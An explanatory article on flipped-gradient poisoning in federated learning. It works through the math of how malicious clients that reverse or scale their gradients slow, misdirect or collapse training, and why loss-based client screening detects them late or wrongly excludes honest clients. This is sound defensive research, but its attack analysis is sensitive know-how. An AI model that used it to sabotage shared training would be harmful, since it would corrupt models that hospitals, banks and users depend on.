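# Flipped-gradient poisoning in federated learning and the limits of loss-based client screening

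## What a federated server sees, and what it cannot check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without any of them handing the data over. Clients may be phones or whole organisations such as hospitals and banks. Each client uses its own data to work out how the shared model should change and sends that change to a central server, which averages the changes it receives and updates the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues, then at Google, introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones as their main case. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in the Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank for predicting credit risk.

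The server cannot directly check what clients send, because the data never leave the clients. In a flipped-gradient attack, a malicious client computes an honest change to the model, reverses its sign and submits the result. The client can still truthfully report how well the current model fits its data, so a server that weights or removes clients based on those reports tends to catch it late, if at all.

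### One round of training

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a training round into five steps. The server picks the clients for the round and sends them the current model. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server then combines the updates and applies the result to the model. On phones, a typical round involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of at least a million, since a device usually joins only when it is idle and plugged in. Researchers call this the cross-device setting. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, and all of them usually take part in every round.

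The model itself is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. To find its loss f_i(θ), client i runs the model on each of its examples, scores the error of each prediction and takes the average. A low loss means a good fit. The gradient g_i is a list as long as θ, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching parameter rises. Moving the parameters a short way against the gradient therefore lowers that client's loss. The server does this for all clients at once:

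θ_{k+1} = θ_k − α Σ w_i g_i

Here k counts rounds and α is the step size, which sets how far the model moves. The aggregation weight w_i is client i's share in the average; the weights are never negative and sum to one. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, each client's weight is its share of all the training examples. Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their gradients for one parameter are 2, 1 and −3. The weighted average is 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.2. With a step size of 0.1, the server lowers the parameter by 0.12, although raising it would have reduced the third client's own loss. FedAvg has no built-in defence, so the server adds whatever vector a client sends at that client's full weight.

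Under FedAvg, clients usually take many steps before they report, because sending a gradient after every small step would take far too much traffic. A client with 600 examples that trains in batches of 50 for 20 local epochs (full passes over its data) takes 240 steps before it sends its new parameters, or the difference between the new and the old. McMahan and colleagues show that when each client takes a single step, averaging the models is equivalent to averaging the gradients. After many steps, the server still treats the difference as a gradient, although it is only a proxy for one.

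The server begins every round by sending all clients the same model, because averaging separately trained networks works better when they start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks for recognising handwritten digits. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model, but when they started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

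A FedAvg client does not send back its loss, so a server that screens by loss has to request it separately. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedLAW, a defence in which each client returns both a gradient and a loss. At the end of a round, such a server holds the model it sent out, plus one vector and one number per client. With secure aggregation, a protocol that hides individual updates, it would hold the sum of the vectors instead of each one.

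### Honest clients that do not look alike

Suppose three honest hospitals train a shared model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. One is a children's hospital, one treats mostly elderly patients, and one has an older scanner that produces grainier images. All three receive the same θ. If most of the training data come from adults, the children's hospital will probably report a high loss, and its gradient will push the parameters in directions that don't help the other two or that make their results worse.

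Data of this kind are heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). If the server could shuffle all the examples and distribute them to clients at random, each client's loss would on average equal the loss over the whole pool. McMahan and colleagues note that without this shuffling, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the overall loss. The mix of data can also change with the time of day. They point out that speakers of American and British English will tend to plug in their phones at different times.

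Parsa and colleagues use a probability, q, to control heterogeneity in their simulations. They sort 200 clients into ten groups, one for each label in a ten-class image dataset. An example goes to the group that matches its label with probability q, and otherwise to one of the other nine groups at random. When q is 0.9 and the classes are about equally common, roughly 90% of the images in the group for the digit 7 are sevens, and each other digit makes up about 1%. When q is 0.6, sevens still make up 60%. A gradient from that group mostly reflects how to recognise a seven, and may have little in common with a gradient from the group for the digit 2.

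Honest updates also vary by chance, because clients usually compute gradients on a random batch of their data. The same honest client with the same model would send a slightly different vector on a second try. A server therefore cannot assume that an unusual client is malicious. Parsa and colleagues note that malicious clients are already hard to detect because the server sees so little of the clients' data and training, and that heterogeneous data make it even harder to tell an unusual honest update from a corrupted one.

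### The threat model

The literature calls a malicious client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may fail in any way. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for attacks and defences, defines it by changing one line of the training algorithm so that a Byzantine client sends arbitrary values where an honest client sends its update. Parsa and colleagues extend this to attackers who may submit any loss as well as any gradient, know everything about the system, and work together.

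The server therefore cannot verify the gradient or the loss that a client reports, because recomputing either would require the client's data. It can count the entries in the gradient vector and measure its length, and many defences shrink vectors that are too long. But it cannot confirm that the vector is the gradient of the loss on the client's real data, that the reported loss is the true average over those data, or that the two came from the same examples. The FedAvg weights are also unverified, because they depend on how many examples each client says it holds.

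Shejwalkar and colleagues narrow the generous assumption that an attacker has full knowledge. They consider access to honest clients' data impractical, although an attacker who has broken into a device can read the model whenever the server selects that device. This limit hardly restrains a flipped-gradient attacker, who only needs to compute its own honest gradient and reverse the sign. It doesn't need to collude either, although attackers who pool their data and updates can build more elaborate attacks.

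The attacker here aims to make the model worse on all inputs, whereas targeted attacks go after chosen inputs and backdoor attacks plant a hidden trigger. Modest damage may go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches 78% to 82% under attack. Its operator has no unattacked copy to compare it with and may well conclude that this is the best the data allow.

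Defences generally assume that the malicious fraction of clients, δ, is below one half, since a coordinated majority could pass itself off as normal. Li and colleagues therefore have every client take part in every round. If the server instead drew ten clients at random from a large population that was 40% malicious, six or more of the ten would be malicious about one time in six. In their main experiments, Parsa and colleagues set δ between 10% and 40%, or 20 to 80 of 200 clients.

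Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues think these figures are far too high for phones. They put the practical ceiling at 0.1% for attackers who can only tamper with data and at 0.01% for attackers who rewrite updates. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

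Their estimate assumes that the operator already keeps out fake clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices fakes at one dollar each, compared with 100 dollars for a real client that the attacker has taken over. In a population of 3,400 honest clients, a 5% malicious share costs 179 dollars with fakes and 17,000 dollars with compromised clients. Against a server that limited the length of updates, the fakes did less damage, lowering accuracy by 1.4 percentage points compared with 3.0 for the compromised clients.

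The risk is harder to judge for hospitals and banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider rewritten updates unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Yet Parsa and colleagues have this setting in mind, with up to 40% of the members hostile, which looks like a worst case rather than a forecast. Still, each compromised member adds more to δ in a small federation, and in a group of ten hospitals a single one makes δ equal to 10%.

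### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt an update at two points. Data poisoning changes the training examples but not the client's software. The usual example is label flipping, in which the attacker replaces label l with L − 1 − l, where L is the number of classes. With ten digits, a 3 becomes a 6. The client still runs the prescribed program, so it computes its gradient and loss correctly, but on false data.

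Update poisoning, which many papers call model poisoning, changes what the client submits and leaves the data alone. The flipped-gradient attack is an example. Update poisoning requires more access than data poisoning, because the attacker must control the client's software, but it allows updates that no dataset could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the vector directly can submit −5 as that derivative.

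The difference shows up in their experiments with plain averaging. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Update poisoning by a tenth as many clients lowered it to 73.4%, a drop five times as large. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 the gap was narrower, with data poisoning lowering accuracy by 1.5 points and update poisoning by 3.7. The update attack first trained the model to do worse, then adjusted the size of the resulting update to get past the server's defence. This is a stronger attack than a plain sign reversal, so the figures do not show how much damage sign reversal would do.

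Gradient inversion is a privacy attack in which someone, usually the server, reconstructs a client's private data from its gradients. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) studies this attack. The flipped-gradient attack is also called an inverse-gradient attack, but in it a client tries to damage the model and doesn't reconstruct any data.

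### Why a server would look at losses

Loss-based screening has several apparent advantages, the first being that it needs little bandwidth or computation. The larger of the two digit-recognition models in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters. At four bytes each, one update is about 6.7 megabytes, which takes nearly seven seconds to upload at 1 megabyte per second, the typical upper limit they expect. A loss takes four bytes. With 200 clients, the server can sort the losses immediately, whereas the gradients contain about 333 million numbers, and comparing every client with every other requires 19,900 comparisons between very long vectors.

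A loss is also easy to interpret, since a high value means that the model fits the client's data badly. Poisoned data often have this effect. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that clients that train on more flipped labels have higher losses, and Parsa and colleagues regard losses as an effective signal against data poisoning. A server might therefore give more weight to clients with low losses and drop those with the highest.

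Such a rule gives a dishonest client a reason to report a loss that is too low, so Parsa and colleagues suggest a filter based on the median absolute deviation. The server finds the median of the reported losses, measures each loss's distance from it, and uses the median of those distances as a unit. If five clients report 0.05, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.62, the median is 0.55 and the unit is 0.05. The server flags the first client because its loss is ten units below the median, while the others are all within two units. Parsa and colleagues present the filter as a first line of defence against naive attackers, and they combine it with limits on the length of each gradient and the weight of each client.

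## How a flipped gradient slows or misdirects training

A flipped gradient cancels part of the honest clients' gradients when they are averaged together. This slows training when all clients hold similar data. If their data differ, the model can converge to parameters that suit no honest client, or fail to converge.

### Variants of the attack

In a plain flip, the malicious client sends −g_i in place of g_i, while in a scaled flip it sends −λg_i. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) use λ = 4 in all their experiments in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*. Attackers also use scales below 1 to get past certain defences.

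When clients take many local steps before they report, the attacker can also choose when to reverse the sign. A malicious client can train honestly and then reverse the whole model update. If honest training would have moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.47, the client reports 0.53, or 0.62 if it also multiplies the change by four. Karakulev and colleagues use this attack. The client can instead reverse every local step, so that it increases its own loss from the start. Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, use this method, called gradient ascent, whenever clients take several local steps. Parsa and colleagues describe malicious clients that compute gradients to reduce the loss and then change the sign, which reads more like reversing the finished update.

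Flipping a client's finished update and running gradient ascent locally produce the same vector if the client takes a single step, but very different vectors over many steps. Suppose a client's loss is ½μθ², where θ is the model's only parameter and μ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient grows with distance from the minimum at zero. If the local step size times μ is 0.1, each honest step removes 10% of the remaining distance, and ten steps cover 65% of the way to the minimum. A client that flips the finished update moves the model 65% of that distance in the wrong direction. Under gradient ascent, the distance grows by 10% at each step, so ten steps move the model 159% of the original distance in the wrong direction. After 40 steps, the figures are 99% for the flipped update and more than 4,400% for gradient ascent.

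In this example, gradient ascent has the same effect as a scaled flip with λ of about 2.4 after ten steps and about 45 after forty. Real networks don't follow a quadratic that far, so 45 is an exaggeration. But honest training tends to slow as it approaches a minimum, while ascent tends to speed up as it leaves one, so the attacks called "sign flipping" in two papers may differ greatly in strength.

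*Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, defines Byzantine resilience in a way that Parsa and colleagues still build on. The definition requires, among other things, that the server's combined vector have, on average, a positive inner product with the true gradient. An inner product is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, and it is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way. A later attack, inner product manipulation, aims to make it negative. The attackers know the average of the honest updates, and they all send that average reversed and scaled. Li and colleagues point out that a client that flips only its own gradient doesn't need to know that average. For the sign-flipping attack, Karakulev and colleagues cite *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi.

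### Similar data: a shorter step

Suppose that all clients have the same weight and that their data are so alike that each computes the same gradient g. The honest share, 1 − δ, sends g, and the malicious share, δ, sends −λg. The server's average is then

(1 − δ)g − δλg = (1 − δ(1 + λ))g

When 40% of clients send plain flips, the factor in front of g is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. The model still moves in the right direction, but each step is a fifth of its normal length. With 20% of clients and λ = 4, the factor is zero and the model does not move. With 40% of clients and λ = 4, the factor is −1, so the server takes a full-length step uphill.

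Li and colleagues derive the same factor for inner product manipulation. With M malicious clients out of K, the average reverses direction once the scale exceeds K/M − 1, which equals 1/δ − 1. Even one client can therefore reverse training by multiplying its gradient by more than 9 in a group of ten hospitals, or by more than 199 among 200 clients. A server can prevent this by limiting the length of each update. If no malicious vector can be longer than g, attackers with similar data must make up half of all clients to stop training.

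With a shorter step, training needs more rounds. If the shared model has the same loss ½μθ², with αμ = 0.1, then without an attack the error shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth of its initial value after 22 rounds. With 40% plain flips, it shrinks by 2% per round, and the same improvement takes 114 rounds. Stopping after 22 rounds would reduce the error by only 36%.

| Malicious fraction δ | Share of the step left, λ = 1 | Rounds to cut the error tenfold, λ = 1 | Share of the step left, λ = 4 | Flip scale that cancels the step |
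|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 28 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 57 | −0.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 114 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Training longer doesn't undo the damage, because flipping gradients shrinks the step but not the noise from random batches. Reversing a noisy vector's sign leaves its noise just as large. In the quadratic example, this noise keeps the model moving around the minimum even after a long run. With 40% plain flips, the average squared distance from the minimum is about 4.8 times what it would be without an attack. The server could regain the lost speed by making its step size five times larger, but the average squared distance would then be 25 times the unattacked figure. The server would also need to know δ to choose the right multiple.

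The results in Karakulev and colleagues are at least consistent with the formula. They trained with 20 clients, of which four or eight were malicious, and each client took ten passes over its data per round. Under FedAvg, accuracy was 10% on all three datasets they tried, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10. Each has ten classes, so guessing would also achieve 10%. The networks were good enough for the task, since FedAvg reached 99%, 89% and 92% under a backdoor attack by four clients, which doesn't target ordinary images.

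At λ = 4, the formula gives a stationary model for four attackers and one that moves uphill at full speed for eight. Accuracy cannot separate the two cases, since an untrained network and one damaged by the attack both score at chance. Karakulev and colleagues also tested up to nine clients that attacked in some rounds and behaved honestly in others. FedAvg's accuracy still ended at 10% on the first two datasets and at 13% on CIFAR-10.

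### Different data: a different destination

When clients hold different data, a reversed gradient does more than shorten the step. The gradient of a loss with its sign changed is the gradient of minus that loss. If F_H is the average loss of the honest clients and F_M that of the malicious ones, a server that averages their vectors is therefore taking steps to minimise

(1 − δ)F_H − δλF_M

Training with flipped gradients improves the model on the honest clients' data while making it worse on the malicious clients' data. This only slows training, as described above, when the two groups have the same loss, but it moves the minimum when their losses differ.

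In a simple example, a model has one parameter, θ, and two groups of clients. The honest group, 60% of clients, has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0. The other 40% have the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. If both groups were honest, the average gradient would be 0.6θ + 0.4(θ − 1), and the model would settle at θ = 0.4, a compromise between the two groups. If the second group flips its gradients, the average becomes 0.6θ − 0.4(θ − 1) = 0.2θ + 0.4, and the model settles at θ = −2.

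The model settles at θ = −2, outside the range between the two groups' best values. The honest group's loss is 0.08 at θ = 0.4 and 2 at θ = −2, which is 25 times as high. Even a model that starts at 0, the best value for the honest group, moves away from it in the first round. At −2, the honest gradients have size 2 and the malicious ones size 3, so they cancel when weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. Longer training only brings the model closer to −2.

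The distance depends heavily on δ. In this example, plain flips put the resting point at −δ/(1 − 2δ), which is −0.125 with 10% malicious clients, −0.33 with 20%, −0.75 with 30%, −2 with 40% and −4.5 with 45%. The denominator is the share of the step that survives in the slowdown formula. As that share shrinks, the same disagreement between the groups moves the resting point further.

Both effects appear when the average is written in terms of the two groups' mean gradients, g_H and g_M:

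(1 − δ(1 + λ))g_H − δλ(g_M − g_H)

The first term is the shortened honest step. The second is a push that depends on how much the groups' gradients differ and is zero if they are identical. In the example, g_M − g_H is always −1, so the push is 0.4 at every point, however well the model fits the honest data.

### Why training can diverge

The model in this example converges because both groups' losses have the same curvature and the honest group is larger. Suppose the malicious group's loss is (θ − 1)² instead, which has twice the curvature. The average gradient is then 0.6θ − 0.8(θ − 1) = −0.2θ + 0.8. It is zero at θ = 4, but that point is a maximum of the function the server is minimising, so the model moves away from it whichever side it starts on. With a step size of 0.1, its distance from 4 grows by 2% per round and doubles about every 35 rounds. This happens even though the malicious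 clients are a minority and haven't scaled their gradients.

A network with millions of parameters has many directions in which a reversed gradient can go largely unopposed. Some parameters matter mostly for images that the honest clients rarely hold, so those clients may contribute almost no gradient to counter the reversed one along those directions.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, makes the problem worse. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it cannot fall below zero but grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Honest clients can therefore reduce the loss by a fixed amount at most, while malicious clients can keep increasing it.

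With 100 classes, a model that guesses evenly gives each label a probability of 0.01 and has a loss of about 4.6. If 40% of the clients flip their gradients, making the model perfect on the honest data lowers the objective by only 0.6 × 4.6, or about 2.8. The objective falls by the same amount if the loss on the malicious clients' data rises from 4.6 to 11.5, which means giving their correct labels a probability of one in 100,000. That loss can keep rising without limit, so the objective has no minimum. In practice, the parameters may grow until the network's output is useless for everyone.

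A client that trains on poisoned data, such as flipped labels, still minimises a loss, although the wrong one. That loss has a floor, and the client's gradients shrink as the model fits the false labels better. A client that flips its gradient climbs its loss instead and has no comparable stopping point.

### Attackers in one group, or spread across all

The same fraction of malicious clients, δ, can do very different amounts of damage depending on which data those clients hold. If the only children's hospital in a federation of ten clients turns malicious, δ is just 10%, but nearly all the gradient information the server receives about children's X-rays has the wrong sign.

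The label groups that Parsa and colleagues use in their simulations allow an exact comparison of spread-out and concentrated attackers for a single gradient step. In this example, 200 clients are split into ten equal groups, one per digit. All digits are equally common and q = 0.9, so 90% of the sevens are with the group for 7. Twenty of the clients make plain flips. If each group has two attackers, 10% of the examples of each digit have a reversed gradient, and each digit keeps 90% − 10% = 80% of its normal effect on the model. If all 20 attackers are in the group for 7, 90% of the sevens have a reversed gradient and 10% have a normal one. The server then trains against sevens at 80% of normal strength, while the other nine digits keep about 98% of their normal effect.

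When 80 attackers are spread across the groups, the gradient for every digit keeps 20% of its normal strength, which only slows training. If the attackers fill four whole groups, the server trains against those four digits at 87% of normal strength and trains on the other six at 91%. A model that gets four digits out of ten wrong cannot score much above 60%, however long it trains, and because the loss has no upper limit, accuracy on the other six may then collapse too. Milder heterogeneity weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. At q = 0.6, four malicious groups still reverse training on their own digits, at 47% of normal strength.

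Scattered attackers therefore mostly slow training, while concentrated ones keep the model from learning part of the task. This comparison covers only the direction of the average gradient, so it does not by itself give a final accuracy. Still, two experiments with the same δ and q may differ in severity if their attackers are spread differently. The concentration need not be planned, since an attacker who breaks in through software that only certain kinds of hospital use could end up controlling clients with similar data.

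### Plain averaging on CIFAR-100

Parsa and colleagues measured the attack's effect on undefended FedAvg using CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset on which random guessing is 1% accurate. They used 200 clients and a small convolutional network. Each client trained for three local epochs per round with a step size of 0.01. The table shows the results for q = 0.6, as well as those for the ten-class CIFAR-10 and for label flipping.

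| FedAvg at q = 0.6 | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the step left by the slowdown formula | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, flipped gradients | 37.56% | 31.46% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, flipped labels | 40.92% | 38.25% | 33.91% | 26.90% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, flipped gradients | 67.83% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, flipped labels | 72.19% | 67.63% | 52.23% | 51.21% |

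A slowdown could explain the CIFAR-100 results with 10% and 20% flipped gradients, but not the drop to chance at 30%. FedAvg reached 43.08% accuracy under the mildest attack in the same experiments, so 10% flipped gradients lowered accuracy by at least 5.5 percentage points and 20% lowered it by at least 11.6, to 31.46%. At 30% malicious, the slowdown formula leaves 40% of every step, so the 400 rounds that Parsa and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, with the same training protocol, would equal about 160 normal ones. By that estimate, the model would be undertrained but still far better than guessing.

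The formula fails here because it requires all clients to have the same gradient, and at q = 0.6 they do not. If training goes well at first, the model begins to fit the honest clients' images and their gradients shrink. The malicious clients' images fit less well, so their gradients stay large or grow, which has the same effect as scaling up a small gradient. The break-even values from the earlier table then apply to the ratio between the two groups' gradients, provided that they point along the same line. To cancel the step, the malicious gradients have to be nine times as long as the honest ones with 10% malicious clients, four times with 20%, 2.33 times with 30% and 1.5 times with 40%. A moderate difference that does little harm at 20% could therefore reverse training at 30%. Once that happens, the loss on the malicious clients' data rises, their gradients may grow further, and nothing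 corrects the model.

Local training adds to the mismatch because the formula describes one gradient per client, while these clients take dozens of steps before they report. Their updates therefore depend on the path each client took through its own data. Honest updates that point in different directions also partly cancel, which leaves a weaker common direction to counter the attack.

This explanation fits the results, but the final accuracies that Parsa and colleagues report here cannot confirm it. They say that other aggregation methods that ended at exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 diverged. FedAvg appears to have diverged too, since its scores were exactly chance, with no variation over five runs.

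With more heterogeneous data, training collapsed at a lower malicious fraction. At q = 0.9, FedAvg's accuracy was at chance on both CIFAR-100 (1%) and CIFAR-10 at every malicious fraction, including 10%, where the slowdown formula predicts a step 80% of its normal size. When 10% of clients flipped labels instead, at the same q, FedAvg reached 31.12% on CIFAR-100 and 61.70% on CIFAR-10, so the uneven data alone did not prevent the model from learning.

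The threshold also varies between datasets in ways that are hard to predict. At q = 0.6 with 20% malicious clients, training had already collapsed on CIFAR-10 but still reached 31.46% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On MNIST, FedAvg reached 74.06% accuracy with 20% malicious clients but was at chance with 40%. An operator could not work out a safe malicious fraction from δ and λ alone, and a model that trains acceptably with 20% of its clients flipping gradients may fail completely if one or two more are compromised.

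## Why reported losses do not reveal a flipped gradient

A client's reported loss depends only on the model the server sent out and the client's own data, so it is the same whether the client then submits g_i, −g_i or −4g_i. Two hospitals with identical data, one honest and one malicious, would report identical losses in that round. A server that looked only at the losses could not tell them apart, however many clients it had and however precisely they reported.

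Reported losses do not reveal a flipped gradient when clients measure them on the model they receive. If the server instead measures the loss after applying a client's update, as in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the loss depends on that update.

A flip can change the reported losses only from the next round on, through the shared model. After one small step, client j's loss changes by about

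−α⟨g_j, Σ w_i v_i⟩

where v_i is the vector that client i submitted and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Client j's own vector is just one term in the sum. Reversing it raises the client's next loss by about 2αw_j‖g_j‖², where ‖g_j‖ is the length of the gradient. With 200 equally weighted clients, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, the rise is 0.0001. The reversal also raises the loss of every other client with similar data by about the same amount. The server sees all these losses fall slightly more slowly than they should, and nothing in them points to the client responsible.

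### Poisoned labels raise the loss

Label flipping is easier to detect from reported losses than gradient flipping because the client computes its loss on the false labels. Suppose a model assigns the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. An honest client's cross-entropy loss is then −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If a client has relabelled all its digits, the model assigns each false label a probability of about 0.011, so the client reports a loss of 4.5, about 43 times as high. A client that flips only its gradient still computes its loss on the correct labels, so it reports the same 0.105 as the honest client.

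The gap in loss between an honest client and one with flipped labels grows during training. An untrained model that guesses evenly has a loss of 2.3 on both true and false labels, so the two clients report the same loss at first. Their losses diverge as the model learns the true labels. A flipped gradient produces no such gap, even as the model improves. Parsa and colleagues likewise note that the server can use both the loss and the gradient against poisoned data, but must rely mainly on the gradient when the data are clean and only the gradient is false.

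Even poisoned labels can be hard to detect from an average loss. A client that relabels one of the ten digits would report about 0.54 in this example, and an honest client with unusual data might report the same. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) describes a related case involving the loss of each client's trained model. An attacker that mislabels one class but has more data than an honest client can have a lower average loss, because its model does better on all the other classes.

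### Loss-only weighting

Parsa and colleagues built a loss-only version of their defence, FedLAW-BSUM, to find out how much the gradients add. Each round has four steps:

1. The server averages the submitted gradients with its current weights, takes a provisional step and sends the resulting model to the clients.
2. Each client returns its loss f_i on the provisional model.
3. The server chooses the weights that minimise Σ w_i f_i. The weights must sum to one, no client may have more than a cap t, and at most s clients may have any weight at all.
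4. The server goes back to the model it started from and repeats the step with the new weights.

The name comes from block successive upper-bound minimisation, a general method that improves one block of variables while holding the others fixed. Here the blocks are the model's parameters and the clients' weights. To update the parameters, the server replaces each client's loss with a quadratic curve that should lie above the true loss. Minimising the combined curves gives an ordinary gradient step.

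A flipped gradient breaks this construction because the server draws the curve from the gradient the client submits. For example, a client with the loss ½θ² at θ = 1 has a true gradient of 1 but submits −1. With a step size of 0.1, the server moves to θ = 1.1. On the curve, this move lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.45, but the actual loss rises to 0.605. The curve is no longer an upper bound, so the server can't rely on it to make progress each round.

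The server sorts the clients by loss and gives each one the cap, starting with the lowest loss, until it has assigned all the weight. To drop four clients out of ten, it sets s to 6 and t to 1/6, which leaves six equal weights and four zeros. A tiny difference in loss can decide whether a client gets any weight. If the sixth-lowest loss is 0.500 and the seventh is 0.501, the first of these clients gets a sixth of the total weight and the other gets nothing. Parsa and colleagues say that, in their experience, updates of this kind are too aggressive.

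A looser cap on each client's weight still leaves the choice nearly all-or-nothing. With 80 malicious clients out of 200, FedLAW was allowed to give weight to up to 120 clients, with each client's weight capped at 1/110. With the same settings, a server that used only losses would give equal weight to the 110 clients with the lowest losses and none to the rest.

### Ten clients with the same loss

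Suppose ten clients all have the loss ½θ², and four of them flip their gradients. The model is at θ = 1 and the step size is 0.1. The server starts with equal weights, so the average gradient is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the provisional model is at θ = 0.98. All ten clients then truthfully report a loss of 0.98²/2 = 0.4802.

Every group of six clients gives the same weighted sum, so the server has no basis for choosing one group over another. If it picks six clients at random, only one of the 210 possible groups contains no attackers.

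| Attackers among the six | Chance | Average gradient | New value of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 11.4% | 0.67 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 42.9% | 0.33 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 38.1% | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 7.1% | −0.33 | 1.033 |

On average the loss-only server keeps 2.4 attackers and 3.6 honest clients, so its expected gradient is 0.2. FedAvg has the same expected gradient without any defence and progresses steadily, while the loss-only server does not move in 38% of rounds and moves uphill in 7%.

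More rounds do not break the tie, because the ten losses are equal whatever the model's parameters are. A server that settles ties in a fixed order, such as by client number, could do even worse, because training stops permanently if three of the first six clients on its list are attackers.

Exact ties are unlikely with real data. But if the small differences between losses come from random batches, or from differences in the data unrelated to who is malicious, attackers are as likely to be selected as in a random draw.

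### Why detection can come late

When clients hold different data, flipped gradients can eventually show up in the losses because the attackers push the model away from their own data. Parsa and colleagues argue that truthful losses delay the attackers' exclusion, but they do not work out how. The earlier two-group example suggests one mechanism, though it is an illustration and not a result from their paper.

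Six honest clients have the loss ½θ², and four attackers have the loss ½(θ − 1)². At θ = 0.5, all ten report a loss of 0.125. The honest gradient is 0.5 and the attackers' true gradient is −0.5, so after the attackers flip theirs, all ten clients submit 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the model moves to 0.45, where the honest clients report a loss of 0.101 and the attackers report 0.151. If the server keeps only the six clients with the lowest losses, it drops all four attackers in the first round.

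If the model instead starts at θ = 1.5, it fits the attackers' data much better than the honest clients' data. The provisional step takes it to 1.43, where the losses are 1.02 for the honest clients and 0.09 for the attackers. The server therefore keeps all four attackers and only two honest clients, which raises the attackers' share of the weight from 40% to 67%.

The model now moves very slowly, reaching only 1.483 after the first round. The server keeps all four attackers for 33 rounds and drops them in the 34th, when the provisional model falls below 0.5 and the honest clients' losses become lower than the attackers'. FedAvg would pass 0.5 after 17 rounds, so for a while the defence is worse than none. It gives a better result in the end because the model then moves toward 0, the honest group's best value, whereas FedAvg continues to −2. If the model starts above 2, however, the server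 never drops the attackers. They outweigh the two remaining honest clients and push the model further and further away, while their losses stay lower than the honest ones.

The delay therefore depends on how well the model fits the attackers' data at the start and how much those data differ from other clients' data. When attackers are spread evenly across the clients, their losses rise and fall with those of honest clients, so they are harder to find this way than attackers who all hold the same kind of data.

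A rising loss doesn't prove that a client is malicious, either. Suppose all ten clients in the example are honest and the model starts at 0.5. The average gradient is 0.1, so the model moves to 0.49. The majority's loss falls to 0.120 while the minority's rises to 0.130, because the larger group has more influence. A server that expects four attackers would drop the four honest clients in the minority. The model would then end up at 0, where the minority's loss is 0.5, compared with 0.18 at the compromise FedAvg reaches.

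The server could not discover from later losses that it had wrongly excluded an honest client, such as a children's hospital. Once the server drops a client, that client's vectors no longer affect the model, so the client's losses follow the same path whether it is honest or not.

A drifting loss is easier to spot when honest losses are close together. Parsa and colleagues measured the spread of honest losses during a backdoor attack by 40% of clients, with q = 0.9. On average, honest losses deviated from their mean by about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, while typical training losses were around 1. This narrow spread should make the attackers' losses easier to detect once they have clearly risen. In some MNIST runs, though, the spread reached about 0.33 in the first few rounds, when the server has the least information about which clients to trust.

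### The comparison between FedLAW and FedLAW-BSUM

Parsa and colleagues tested the claim about delay on MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious, and q = 0.9. Each client trained a three-layer network for three local epochs per round. The test covered flipped labels, a backdoor, flipped gradients and a "double attack", in which two attackers flipped their gradients and two sent randomly altered model parameters.

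Under the flipped-gradient attack, loss-only weighting eventually reduced the attackers' weights to almost nothing, but it took longer than FedLAW, which also uses the gradients. Accuracy also rose more slowly and ended lower with loss-only weighting. The same was true under the double attack. FedLAW also matched or beat loss-only weighting against flipped labels and the backdoor, but its advantage was largest when attackers tampered with the gradients.

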